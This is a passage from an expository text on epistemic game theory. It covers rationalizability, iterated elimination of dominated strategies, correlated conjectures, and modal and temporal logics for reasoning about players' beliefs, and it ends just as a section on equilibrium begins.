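G(m, q) = Σ q(t) [u(m, t) − u(s, t)], summing over all t in X.

The adversary's mixture q is a probability distribution over X, which is exactly what a conjecture is. By assumption s is not a best response to any q, so Ann always has a reply to q with a positive gain. Let v be the gain from her best reply when the adversary picks the q that makes this gain as small as possible. Then v is positive too. The minimax theorem states that

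min over q of max over m of G(m, q) = max over m of min over q of G(m, q).

The left side is v. The right side is the most that Ann can guarantee if she has to fix her mixture before learning q. So one mixture gains at least v against every q, including each q that puts all its probability on a single element of X. That mixture strictly dominates s, which completes the proof.

A small example shows the lemma at work. These are Ann's payoffs in a game where Bob chooses left or right:

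| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 3 | 0 |
| **middle** | 0 | 3 |
| **bottom** | 1 | 1 |

Neither top nor middle dominates bottom, since each yields 0 in one column. If Ann assigns probability q to left, her expected payoff is 3q from top, 3(1 − q) from middle, and 1 from bottom. The better of top and middle yields at least 1.5 whatever q is, so bottom is never a best response. By the lemma, some mixture must dominate it. An even mixture of top and middle yields 1.5 in both columns, so it dominates bottom. So does any mixture of the two that gives top a weight strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

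Ann need not randomise herself. The mixture allows an observer who does not know her conjecture to see that bottom cannot be her choice.

Deleting bottom depends on utilities that measure more than the order of Ann's preferences. If bottom gave her a utility of 2 in both columns, she would still rank the outcomes in the same order, but bottom would be her best response when q is one half. An observer who knows only how the players rank the outcomes must therefore keep bottom. Bonanno proves a version of the theorem below for this case. It replaces expected utility with his weaker test of rationality, described earlier, and the observer deletes a strategy only if another pure strategy strictly dominates it.

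### The theorem

The main result has two parts:

1. In any type space for a finite game, if the players are rational and have common belief in rationality, then the strategies they choose survive iterated elimination.
2. Every finite game has a type space in which the profiles compatible with rationality and common belief in rationality are exactly the profiles that survive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits both parts to Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, and Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*. It adds that the result has been called the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory.

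The first part follows because, by induction on n, if a strategy-type pair survives n rounds of the type procedure, then the strategy survives n rounds of elimination in the matrix.

For n = 1, the strategy is a best response to the type's conjecture. By the lemma, nothing strictly dominates it, so it survives the first round of elimination in the matrix.

Now suppose the claim holds for n, and take a pair (s, t) that survives n + 1 rounds. The type t gives probability 1 to opponents' pairs that survived n rounds. By the induction hypothesis, the strategies in those pairs survived n rounds in the matrix, so t's conjecture gives positive probability only to strategies that remain in the matrix. Since s is a best response to that conjecture, the lemma implies that no strategy strictly dominates s against the opponents' remaining strategies. The pair (s, t) also survived the first n rounds,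 so s was still in the matrix when round n + 1 began, and it survives that round. This proves the claim. If the players are rational and have common belief in rationality, their pairs survive every round, so their strategies do too.

To prove the second part, we construct a type space. Nothing strictly dominates a surviving strategy relative to the other survivors, so by the lemma it is a best response to some conjecture over the opponents' surviving strategies. We give each surviving strategy its own type, which holds such a conjecture and is certain that each opponent has the type assigned to the strategy they play. Every type is then certain that the opponents are rational, certain that they are certain of this, and so on without end.

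In the running example this gives four types. With the type for x, Ann is certain that Bob chooses l and has the type for l. With the type for l, Bob is certain that Ann chooses x and has the type for x. The types for y and c have corresponding beliefs about each other. All four profiles can occur, including (x, c), where Ann is certain that Bob chooses l and Bob is certain that Ann chooses y. Both are wrong, but both are rational and have common belief in rationality.

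Requiring the players' beliefs to be true does not sharpen the prediction. Bonanno shows that common knowledge of rationality allows exactly the same profiles as common belief in rationality. He builds a model with one world for each surviving profile, in which each player knows their own choice and nothing more about which of these worlds is actual. In the running example, Ann at (x, c) knows that she has chosen x and that Bob has chosen l or c. She may think l much more likely, but she has not ruled out c, so none of her knowledge is false.

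The surviving strategies can also be described without rounds of elimination. Brandenburger and Dekel define a best reply set as a collection of strategies for each player in which every strategy is a best response to some conjecture over the opponents' strategies in the collection. The rationalizable strategies are those that belong to at least one best reply set. In the running example, {x} for Ann and {l} for Bob form a best reply set, since x and l are best responses to each other. No best reply set contains z. Such a set would also have to contain r, because z is a best response only to conjectures that give r positive probability, but r is not a best response to any conjecture.

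A quick way to show that a rational player might choose a certain strategy is to find one best reply set that contains it. Showing that she would not choose it requires carrying out the eliminations.

### How much the theorem leaves open

In some games the theorem excludes nothing. In matching pennies, the player who wants to match has heads as a best response if she expects heads, and tails if she expects tails. Her opponent's best response is the opposite of whatever he expects her to play. All four strategy profiles therefore survive, and an observer who knows there is common belief in rationality still can't rule out any choice.

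The surviving set need not contain an equilibrium in pure strategies. In Bonanno's main example player 1 chooses a column and player 2 a row, and player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | 6, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **f** | 4, 4 | 6, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **g** | 4, 1 | 0, 2 | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **h** | 3, 0 | 5, 1 | 4, 0 | 6, 1 |

We first eliminate h, because g strictly dominates it. We then eliminate D, which is dominated by C, then g, which is dominated by f, and finally C, which is dominated by A. This leaves A and B for player 1 and e and f for player 2. In each of the four remaining profiles, one player would do better by switching. At (A, e) player 2 prefers f, at (A, f) player 1 prefers B, at (B, f) player 2 prefers e, and at (B, e) player 1 prefers A. Whatever pure strategies the players choose, at least one of them will regret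 their choice, even if both are rational and have common belief in rationality.

A particular type space may allow fewer profiles than the theorem does, as the one-type models of the previous section did, because the theorem guarantees only that some type space allows all the survivors. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) show in *Iterated Dominance Revisited* that, without further topological conditions, this problem can remain even in a complete type structure, one that includes every possible belief about the other players' strategies and types. They construct a finite game and a complete type structure in which rationality and common belief in rationality cannot hold together at any state, even though some strategies always survive iterated elimination.

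### Finitely many orders of belief

The induction proof also shows how much an observer can predict from a limited number of orders of belief. Rationality alone justifies one round of elimination. Adding every player's belief that the others are rational justifies a second round, and each further order of belief justifies one more. Tan and Werlang characterise this correspondence between the players' knowledge of one another's rationality and the strategies they can successively eliminate.

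In Bonanno's game, ruling out g takes three rounds. The model in the previous section contains a world where player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses g. Both players are rational there, and each believes that the other is. Player 2 chooses g because he expects player 1 to choose D, and g does as well as any other strategy against D. He thinks she would choose D because she thinks he might choose h. So he believes that she is rational, but he does not believe that she believes he is. To exclude g, an observer would need player 2 to hold that second belief as well.

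No finite game requires the whole infinite hierarchy of beliefs. Every round before the procedure stops deletes at least one strategy, and each player always keeps at least one. If two players have four strategies each, at most six strategies can be deleted, so there are at most six rounds of deletion. Rationality justifies the first round, and five orders of belief justify the rest. Bonanno's game needs only three orders of belief.

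If a game has infinitely many strategies, the rounds of elimination may never end, and a further round may still delete some strategies that survive every finite round. Apt and Zvesper (2018), in *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, prove a version of the theorem's first part for such games by letting elimination continue beyond any infinite sequence of rounds.

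The same kind of reasoning works when players do not know one another's payoffs. In an example from Bach and Perea, Alice and Bob each choose a colour to wear to a party. Both get 0 if they wear the same colour. Otherwise, each gets 3 for wearing their favourite colour, 2 for the next and 1 for the last. Alice likes blue best, then red, then yellow. She remembers only that Bob ranks the colours either red, yellow, blue or yellow, blue, red.

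Wearing yellow is worth at most 1 to Alice. Choosing blue with probability 0.4 and red with probability 0.6 is worth 1.2 to her if Bob wears blue or red, and 2.4 if he wears yellow. So she will not wear yellow. For the same reason, Bob will not wear his least favourite colour, but this does not yet help Alice because she does not know which colour that is.

In the second round, Bob assumes that Alice will not wear yellow. If yellow is his favourite, he can now wear it and be sure of getting 3. If red is his favourite, blue is his last choice, which he has already ruled out. Either way, he will not wear blue. In the third round, Alice therefore chooses blue, which is sure to get her 3. In the fourth, Bob expects Alice to wear blue, so he wears his favourite, red or yellow. An observer can predict Alice's colour without knowing Bob's tastes, but must assume that she believes Bob is rational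 and believes that he believes she is rational.

### Conjectures about several opponents

With more than two players, the prediction also depends on whether a player may think that the opponents' choices are correlated. Suppose Charles is playing against Ann and Bob. If he treats their choices as independent, the probability he gives to each pair of choices is the product of their separate probabilities. If he allows for correlation, he can use any probability distribution over the pairs.

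The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with an example from *Intrinsic correlation in games* (Brandenburger and Friedenberg 2008). Ann chooses up or down, Bob chooses left or right, and Charles chooses M1, M2 or M3. Each cell lists the payoffs of Ann, Bob and Charles in that order.

| | up, left | up, right | down, left | down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M1** | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
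| **M2** | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 2 |
| **M3** | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |

Charles gets 3 from M1 if Ann goes up, and 3 from M3 if she goes down. He gets 2 from M2, but only if Ann and Bob choose up and left or down and right. Suppose he gives each of these combinations a probability of one half. Then his expected payoff is 1.5 from either M1 or M3 and 2 from M2, so M2 is his best response.

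If he treats the choices as independent, M2 is never best. Let a be the probability that Ann goes up and b the probability that Bob goes left. The expected payoffs are

- M1: 3a
- M2: 2ab + 2(1 − a)(1 − b)
- M3: 3(1 − a)

Let k be the larger of a and 1 − a. Then M2 is worth at most 2kb + 2k(1 − b) = 2k, while the better of M1 and M3 is worth 3k. For example, if a and b are both one half, M2 is worth 1, because Charles now gives a probability of one half to combinations in which M2 pays nothing.

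Allowing correlated conjectures has a large effect on the prediction. If they are allowed, M2 survives. Down then survives for Ann too, because it gives her the same payoff as up if she is certain that Bob chooses right and Charles chooses M2. Right survives for Bob for a similar reason, so all twelve profiles remain. If conjectures must be independent, M2 is eliminated in the first round. Up then always gives Ann 1 and down gives her 0, and left and right do the same for Bob, so down and right are eliminated in the second round. Charles then expects up and chooses M1, which leaves only one profile.

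Ann's down and Bob's right survive here only because of ties, but the difference between the two predictions does not depend on ties. In a similar game from Brandenburger and Dekel, the middle option, which corresponds to M2, gives the third player 0.7 in the two matching combinations, and the other two options give 1 where M1 and M3 gave 3. The first two players each get 2 in those combinations, so down is strictly better than up for a player who expects right and the middle option. Correlated conjectures again allow the middle option, with an expected payoff of 0.7, but independent conjectures exclude it and leave the third player with a payoff of 1.

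The two predictions differ because, when there are several opponents, the adversary in the lemma's proof chooses a combination of their strategies, and a mixture over combinations can be correlated. Iterated elimination therefore gives the prediction for players whose conjectures may be correlated. Bernheim and Pearce originally required independence, so in games with three or more players their rationalizable strategies can form a smaller set. To find that set, an observer must check directly for best responses to independent conjectures, since M2 is not strictly dominated even though it is not a best response to any independent conjecture.

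The appropriate version depends on what the players may think about one another. Brandenburger and Dekel consider independent conjectures suitable for a laboratory, where the players sit in separate rooms and the experimenter has modelled any signals they share. They prefer correlated conjectures for situations with many shared signals that the model leaves out.

But Charles's beliefs about Ann's and Bob's choices can be correlated even when the players are in separate rooms. Brandenburger and Friedenberg trace this correlation to the players' belief hierarchies, which are already part of the epistemic description of a game. Charles may think that Ann and Bob learned to play from the same teacher but not know which of two approaches the teacher favoured. If he found out that Ann had gone down, he would have reason to think that Bob had gone right, although neither influenced the other. An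 observer who insists on independence therefore assumes both that the players act separately and that Charles would learn nothing about Bob's choice from hearing about Ann's.

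## Proving and checking predictions in a formal logic

An informal argument can rely on an assumption such as independence without anyone noticing. A formal proof makes such assumptions explicit, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Logicians have rewritten the argument for iterated elimination as a formal proof. A computer can then check the proof, or check whether a prediction holds in a particular model.

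### A language for choices, preferences and beliefs

Bonanno's language has two kinds of atoms, which are its simplest formulas. One kind describes choices, so the atom x means Ann chooses x. The other kind compares two of a player's strategies, given what the other player actually chooses. For example, x ≻_A z means x is better for Ann than z, and x ≽_A z means x is at least as good. A comparison can be true at one world and false at another. In the running example, x ≻_A z is true wherever Bob chooses l or c, and false wherever he chooses r.

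Longer formulas are built from atoms using ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and a belief operator for each player. B_A φ means that Ann believes φ, and B_B φ means that Bob does. Beliefs obey the earlier principles of consistency and introspection. Players also believe every formula provable in the logic (necessitation), and a player who believes both φ and φ → ψ also believes ψ.

Bonanno then adds axioms about choice. For Ann they are:

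- x ∨ y ∨ z: she chooses at least one row.
- ¬(x ∧ y), ¬(x ∧ z) and ¬(y ∧ z): she does not choose two.
- x → B_A x, and likewise for y and z: she believes that she is choosing what she is in fact choosing.

Two more axioms ensure that Ann can compare any two of her strategies, and that one strategy is better than another exactly when it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. Bonanno uses the choice axioms and the rules for belief to prove, in twelve lines, that if Ann believes she is choosing x, then she is choosing x.

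Common belief looks harder to express, because its definition has infinitely many levels. But three axioms are enough, the first two of which also apply to Bob:

- CBφ → B_A φ
- CBφ → B_A CBφ
- CB(φ → (B_A φ ∧ B_B φ)) → ((B_A φ ∧ B_B φ) → CBφ)

The third works like mathematical induction. If it is common belief that both players believe φ whenever φ is true, then one level of mutual belief in φ implies all the higher levels.

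Rationality requires one more axiom. For any strategy s of player i and any alternative t,

s → ¬B_i(t ≻_i s).

In words, a player who chooses s does not believe that t is better. This is a version of Bonanno's weak test of rationality, and it uses no probabilities.

### Deriving an elimination

The following proof shows that Ann does not choose z. Lines 1 and 5 come from the payoff matrix and are true at every world in any model of the running example.

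| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | l ≻_B r | payoffs |
| 2 | B_B(l ≻_B r) | line 1, necessitation |
| 3 | r → ¬B_B(l ≻_B r) | rationality axiom for Bob |
| 4 | ¬r | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | (l ∨ c) → (x ≻_A z) | payoffs |
| 6 | l ∨ c ∨ r | Bob chooses at least one column |
| 7 | x ≻_A z | lines 4, 5 and 6 |
| 8 | B_A(x ≻_A z) | line 7, necessitation |
| 9 | z → ¬B_A(x ≻_A z) | rationality axiom for Ann |
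| 10 | ¬z | lines 8 and 9 |

Line 8 applies necessitation to line 7 to derive that Ann believes it. Since line 7 depends on Bob's rationality through lines 3 and 4, this step introduces Ann's belief in Bob's rationality. One can apply necessitation to an axiom any number of times, so making rationality an axiom amounts to assuming common belief in it, even in a language without the symbol CB. Bonanno proves that if the rationality axiom holds throughout a model, the profile at every world survives elimination by pure strategies, and that some such model contains all the surviving profiles.

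To see which beliefs an elimination needs, one can make rationality a premise instead of an axiom. Let RAT_A and RAT_B now stand for formulas that Ann and Bob are rational in the weak sense. The proof becomes three steps:

- RAT_B → ¬r
- B_A RAT_B → B_A ¬r
- (RAT_A ∧ B_A RAT_B) → ¬z

Zvesper (2010), in *Playing with Information*, uses formulas like these for a game that needs more rounds. Here Ann chooses the column and Bob the row, and Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

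| | U | M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **R** | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |

C is better than R for Bob whatever Ann chooses, so RAT_B implies ¬R. Without R, M is always better than D for Ann, so RAT_A ∧ B_A RAT_B implies ¬D. Without D, L is always better than C for Bob, so RAT_B ∧ B_B(RAT_A ∧ B_A RAT_B) implies ¬C. Ann's best response to L is U, so RAT_A ∧ B_A(RAT_B ∧ B_B(RAT_A ∧ B_A RAT_B)) implies ¬M, which leaves only (U, L). The nesting depth of the belief operators is the order of belief that each prediction requires, from zero for ¬R to three for ¬M.

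Formulas such as x ∨ y ∨ z list every strategy, which is impossible if there are infinitely many. *Proof-theoretic Analysis of Rationality for Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2010) solves this problem with two languages. The first can quantify over strategies and expresses conditions such as being a best response. The second has belief operators and fixpoint formulas, which define a property in terms of itself. Common belief in φ, for instance, is the weakest condition under which everyone believes both φ and that the condition itself holds.

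### What comparisons leave out

Bonanno's axiom cannot exclude a strategy that only a mixture dominates, such as bottom in the earlier example. Top is better than bottom if Bob chooses left, and middle is better than bottom if he chooses right. If Ann considers both columns possible, she believes that top or middle is better than bottom, but she does not believe it of either one in particular. The axiom forbids bottom only if she believes that a particular alternative is better.

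A stricter axiom could forbid bottom whenever Ann believes that some other choice is better, even if she has no belief about which one, but this would also exclude some rational choices. As noted earlier, bottom would be a best response to some conjectures if its payoff were 2 instead of 1. The comparisons at each world are the same with either payoff, so no formula built from comparisons, choices and non-probabilistic beliefs can distinguish the two cases.

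Bonanno gets sharper predictions in another way, with a stronger axiom. It forbids a player to choose s if the player believes that t is at least as good and considers it possible that t is better. The gain appears when the players have knowledge instead of belief, as in this game, where player 1 chooses the column and player 1's payoff comes first:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **d** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 4 |
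| **e** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **f** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

No pure strategy strictly dominates another, so the weaker axiom allows all nine profiles. The stronger axiom excludes (B, e), because f gives player 2 a higher payoff than e against B and never gives him a lower one. If player 1 has chosen B, player 2 cannot know that she has not, so he must consider it possible that f is better. The stronger axiom still allows (A, e), because he may know that she has chosen A, against which e and f give him the same payoff.

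The procedure therefore deletes single cells instead of whole strategies. The first round removes (B, e) and (C, f), the second removes (B, d), (B, f) and (C, e), and the third removes (C, d). Only the three profiles in column A remain. If false beliefs were possible, player 2 could choose e against B because he was wrongly certain of A. So knowledge and belief give different predictions here, although they gave the same one under the weaker test. According to Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)*, the procedure is a pure-strategy version of one that Stalnaker introduced in 1994.

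### Rationality as an atom

*Reasoning about rationality* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2017) treats rationality as an atom instead of defining it by comparisons. In its language, RAT_A means that Ann's choice is best according to a decision rule the modeller has fixed in advance, such as maximising expected utility. Belief again means probability 1.

Their axioms depend on a calculation outside the logic. For each of Ann's strategies, the modeller works out which sets of Bob's choices support it. A set supports a strategy if the strategy is best under some probabilities that are positive for every choice in the set and zero for all others. One axiom is that if Ann plays a strategy rationally, the set of Bob's choices she considers possible must support it. A matching axiom covers strategies that she plays irrationally.

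In the running example, a set supports z exactly when it includes r. So if Ann plays z and is rational, she considers r possible. If she considers only r possible, z is certainly best, so if she plays z irrationally, she must consider l or c possible. If she considers both l and r possible, the axioms leave open whether z is rational, because that depends on how likely she considers r, which the language cannot express.

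No set supports bottom in the mixture example, so the axiom implies that Ann cannot both play bottom and be rational. No mixture or probability appears in this derivation, because the modeller has already done the arithmetic. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that their axioms are sound and complete, meaning that the provable formulas are exactly those true at every world of every model. They find it notable that the axioms capture everything the language can express about rationality.

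They also prove this for other decision rules. A maximin player chooses the strategy whose worst outcome, among those she considers possible, is best. If Ann follows this rule in the running example and has not ruled out r, she chooses y, because it gives her at least 1, while x and z can give her 0. If she then learns that Bob is rational and rules out r, the worst outcome of x also becomes 1, so she may choose either x or y, and her choice becomes harder to predict.

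A player may make a choice that fits a rule without following that rule. Ann might choose y because she follows maximin, or because she maximises expected utility and assigns c a high probability. Bjorndahl and colleagues therefore add atoms for the rule a player is actually using, so that players can be uncertain about one another's rules.

### Solution concepts inside the language

In *A Modal Logic of Epistemic Games*, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2010) express more of game theory in the logic's own language. They start from the joint actions of groups, what holds at every profile of the game, what holds at every profile that a player likes at least as much as the current one, and knowledge. They use these to define best responses, Nash equilibrium, rationality, and survival of a given number of rounds of elimination. In his thesis *Voir, savoir, faire*, which contains a version of the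 same logic, Schwarzentruber (2010) points out that Bonanno defines the elimination procedure only in the language used to talk about the logic.

The main differences between the three systems are these:

| | Bonanno | Bjorndahl and colleagues | Lorini and Schwarzentruber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | choices, comparisons, belief | choices, rationality, belief | joint actions, profiles, preferences, knowledge |
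| Test of rationality | no alternative that the player believes better | any fixed decision rule | no alternative that the player knows to be better |
| Rules out strategies that only a mixture dominates | no | yes, for expected utility | no |
| Result about the axioms | rationality axiom characterises elimination by pure strategies | complete | complete |

Schwarzentruber proves that satisfiability in his basic system (whether a formula is true at some world in some model) is NP-complete. It is therefore only as hard as in ordinary propositional logic, which is surprising for a logic of several players' knowledge. This is because the system allows at most one world for each profile of a game, and players know which game they are playing. Together, these conditions limit the size of the models one has to search when the number of players and actions is fixed. But allowing only one world per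 profile also rules out the earlier ten-world model, in which (x, l) and w* have the same profile but Bob has different information.

If players may be uncertain about the game, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete whenever there are at least two players or two actions. A PSPACE problem can be solved with memory that grows at most as a fixed power of the input size, but it may take exponentially long. This uncertainty also weakens the prediction, as Schwarzentruber shows with a burglary. A thief can enter by the main door or the back door, and the owner can do nothing or lock both doors and switch on a camera at the main door. The owner always does better by locking the doors and switching on the camera. Once the thief expects that, the back door is better, because the camera would reveal the thief's identity.

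Elimination therefore excludes the main door in the second round. But if the thief cannot rule out a different game, in which the burglary succeeds whichever door the thief uses and whatever the owner does, then choosing the main door is rational, because in that game it is as good as the back door. The thief may therefore use the main door even when the players have mutual knowledge of rationality at every finite level.

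Lorini and Schwarzentruber distinguish several kinds of knowledge about a game and give each its own axiom. A poker player, for instance, knows that everyone can check, bet or fold, but does not know how the others rank the outcomes, because their cards are hidden. Lorini and Schwarzentruber also prove Harsanyi's claim that one can reduce all uncertainty about the structure of a game to uncertainty about payoffs.

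### Announcing rationality

In 2007 the logician Johan van Benthem described iterated elimination as a series of public announcements. In the running example, the initial model has nine worlds, and each player knows only their own choice. The players truthfully and publicly announce that they are rational, and everyone discards the worlds where this is false. Bob is irrational in the three worlds where he chooses r, so six worlds remain. Ann now knows that Bob has chosen l or c, and x is better for her than z against both, so repeating the announcement removes the two remaining worlds where she chooses z. A third announcement changes nothing, and the four worlds left are the four profiles that survive iterated elimination.

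The second announcement uses the same words as the first but is still informative, because the players' knowledge has changed in between. At (z, l), Ann is rational before the first announcement, since for all she knows Bob has chosen r. Afterwards she knows that he has not, and her choice is no longer rational. Apt and Zvesper, in *Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, stress that the announcements are not moves that players could use to mislead one another. The players follow a fixed protocol, and the process represents how they learn what to expect.

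Apt and Zvesper extend van Benthem's result to infinite games and to many other standards of good choice. They first consider announcements that a player will use only optimal strategies, without any mention of knowledge. Even these can go wrong if the model leaves out some combinations of choices (profiles). Suppose it has only two worlds, (up, left) and (down, right). If Ann announces that she will go up and Bob that he will go right, no world remains, although (up, right) is a profile of the game. A model with one world for every profile avoids this problem.

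The effect of announcing rationality also depends on which strategies the players compare. In the nine-world model, Bob knows his own choice, so at (x, r) the part of the game that he considers possible contains only column r. If he compares r only with the strategies in that part, he finds nothing better, and r counts as rational. Every player then counts as rational in every world, and the announcements eliminate no worlds. Apt and Zvesper therefore require a "global" standard, under which players compare their choice with every strategy in the original game.

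*The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games* (2010) shows that the general link between common belief in rationality and elimination also requires a monotonic standard. A standard is monotonic if a strategy that is acceptable against a set of opponents' choices remains acceptable when the set grows. Avoiding strictly dominated strategies is a monotonic standard, but avoiding weakly dominated ones is not. If the owner in the burglary example is certain to do nothing, the two doors are equally good. If the security procedure is also possible, the back door is never worse and sometimes better, so the main door becomes weakly dominated.

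Lorini and Schwarzentruber use announcements to shorten formulas. In their basic language, the formula for surviving n rounds of elimination grows exponentially with n. With an announcement that removes strictly dominated strategies, it grows linearly. They also give axioms for translating any formula with announcements into one without them, so announcements don't let the language express anything new.

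### Checking a model

A model checker is a program that takes a model and a formula and finds the worlds where the formula is true. It evaluates the simplest parts of the formula first and works up to the whole. In the ten-world model with the earlier probabilities and expected-utility test, both players are rational at seven worlds. Only two of these, (y, l) and (y, c), are worlds where both players also believe that both are rational. The only world where both believe that they both believe this is (y, c), and the next level of belief holds nowhere. A checker finds these sets of worlds by looking up, at each world, which worlds the players consider possible.

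Testing satisfiability is harder because it requires searching through all possible models. In a complete system, a formula is provable exactly if its negation is unsatisfiable. In the running example, no model satisfies z ∧ RAT_A ∧ B_A RAT_B. Without the last conjunct, some models satisfy z ∧ RAT_A, because Ann may then expect r.

Charrier and Schwarzentruber compare the difficulty of the two problems in *Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Common Knowledge*. Their "events" include public announcements and more complicated changes in information, such as private messages.

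| Language | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Knowledge and common knowledge | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Knowledge and events | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Knowledge, common knowledge and events | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Problems in P can be solved in time that grows at most as a fixed power of the input size. EXPTIME allows exponential time, NEXPTIME allows exponential time for a procedure that can also make guesses, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. These are worst cases for arbitrary formulas, and the reasoning in a particular game may be easy. Still, Schwarzentruber asks whether players with limited resources can carry out the best-response reasoning that game theory attributes to them.

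An observer who only wants to know which strategies survive in a finite game can run the elimination algorithm directly on the payoffs, without a proof or a model checker. Linear programming finds any dominating mixtures in polynomial time. A model checker is useful when the observer wants to study a particular pattern of information, such as one where a friend may have told Bob what Ann will do. But someone has to build the model first, and it can be large. A game with ten players and three actions each has 59,049 profiles, even before anyone adds worlds for different beliefs.

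A proof is the right tool for showing that a claim holds for all models of a game, or for all games. A model checker can refute such a claim by finding one counterexample, but it can't establish the claim by checking models one at a time if there are infinitely many. A proof also identifies a set of premises that is enough for the prediction.

### Reasoning about play over time

When play continues for many moves, an observer may want to predict what will eventually happen or what will never happen. Computer scientists represent such a game as a graph of states, in which the players' moves at each state determine the next one. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that a group of players has a strategy that guarantees some result whatever the others do. A program can check an ATL formula in polynomial time if the players always know the current state.

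Suppose Ann and Bob play the running example every morning, and their joint project continues as long as each gets at least 1. Neither can guarantee this alone. If Bob chooses r, he gets 0 whatever Ann does, and if Ann chooses z, she gets 0 against both l and c. Together they can guarantee it, for instance by choosing x and l every morning. But a guarantee must hold whatever the others do, even if Bob chooses r, which he would not do in the one-move game if he were rational.

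Bulling, Jamroga and Dix extend ATL so that one can specify a set of plausible strategy profiles and ask what happens if the players keep to them. The set might contain the Nash equilibria, the undominated strategies, or the Pareto-optimal profiles, from which no change can benefit one player without harming another. Suppose the plausible profiles are those in which Ann chooses x or y every morning and Bob chooses l or c. Then each of them always gets at least 1, so the project continues forever, even if they never coordinate.

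This conclusion depends on the choice of plausible profiles. Bob may accept a loss one morning to influence what Ann does the next, so the actions that survive in the one-move game need not be the only reasonable ones in the repeated game. One can also base the set of plausible profiles on something other than rationality. In a paper in the volume by Bonanno and colleagues, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge use laws that forbid certain actions, and ask what agents can achieve if only some of them obey.

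Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge also extended ATL, to counterfactual ATL (CATL), which has an operator for what would be true if a player committed to a certain strategy. For example, if Ann committed to x, Bob could get 3 by choosing l. If she committed to z, he could get 4 by choosing l, but she would get 0. Comparing such commitments makes it possible to express that a profile is a Nash equilibrium. The operator restricts what Ann does, but does not by itself imply that Bob knows about her commitment.

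Suppose Bob has already chosen l or c, and Ann cannot see which. She knows that one of her actions gives her 3, but that action is x in one case and y in the other. She does not know which to choose, so she cannot make sure of getting 3. To express both kinds of knowledge, a logic must distinguish knowing that a strategy exists from knowing of a particular strategy that it works. *Satisfiability of Alternating-time Temporal Epistemic Logic through Tableaux* (Belardinelli, 2014) gives a procedure for testing whether formulas are satisfiable in a logic that adds individual knowledge to ATL.

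A player may also see a move without knowing the strategy behind it. If Bob chose l this morning, he may plan to choose l every day, or to choose l tomorrow only if Ann chose x today. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) makes the players' strategies part of each state. One can then ask what Ann knows from the moves she has seen, and what she would know if she also learned Bob's strategy.

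In ATL, a group has the ability to achieve a goal if some joint strategy achieves it. Ann and Bob therefore have the ability to get 3 each, even though they might not know which of the two suitable profiles to aim for. Liang and Liu build on a stricter definition, under which a group has joint ability only if every joint strategy that survives iterated elimination achieves the goal. Under this definition, Ann and Bob have the joint ability to get at least 1 each, but not 3 each, because (x, c) also survives. In Liang and Liu's logic, the elimination depends on the players' beliefs about the world, which may be false.

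### Stating and correcting expectations

Belief operators can express that Ann is certain of l, or that she considers it possible, but not that she thinks it 60 per cent likely. Bjorndahl and colleagues discuss a richer language whose formulas are inequalities between probabilities. If P_A(r) is Ann's probability for r, then choosing z is rational exactly if it is worth at least as much as x and at least as much as y:

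4P_A(r) ≥ 3P_A(l) + P_A(c)

4P_A(r) ≥ P_A(l) + 3P_A(c) + P_A(r)

Her three probabilities add up to 1, so adding the inequalities gives 11P_A(r) ≥ 4. This proves, within the logic, the earlier result that z can be best only if she gives r a probability of at least 4/11.

Bjorndahl and colleagues consider it a drawback that, in such a language, expected-utility rationality is just an abbreviation for a list of inequalities and the axioms concern probability in general. They are more interested in Lorini's approach because it shows how solution concepts depend on the players' attitudes. It defines several of these concepts in terms of knowledge, belief and "strong belief", without using numbers.

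Once expectations are explicit, one can also describe what happens when someone corrects them. In the earlier case, Ann chooses x because she is certain of l, while Bob chooses c because he is certain of y. Ann's expectation is false, since B_A l is true but l is not. Deleting worlds cannot model the correction, because if Ann learns that Bob is choosing c, she has to discard every world she considered possible and is left with no consistent beliefs. In another paper in the volume by Bonanno and colleagues, Baltag and Smets handle such surprises by ranking worlds from more to less plausible. When the new information excludes the worlds Ann believed in, she moves to the most plausible ones that remain.

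The effect of the correction depends on who hears it. Suppose a friend knows both plans and tells Ann, before she acts, that Bob plans to choose c. She switches to y, which makes Bob's false expectation true, and both get 3. But if the friend also tells Bob that Ann plans to choose x, he switches to l while she switches to y. They then get only 1 each, even though each responded rationally to an accurate report of the other's plan.

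## What must be added to predict an equilibrium

In the running example, Ann and Bob can be rational, have common belief in rationality, and still play (x, c), which is not an equilibrium. Both players are then wrong about what the other will choose. More belief in each other's rationality would not correct either of them, because each expects a choice that a rational player could make. To predict an equilibrium, an observer has to add an assumption about how accurate the players' beliefs are.

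### When each player knows the other's choice

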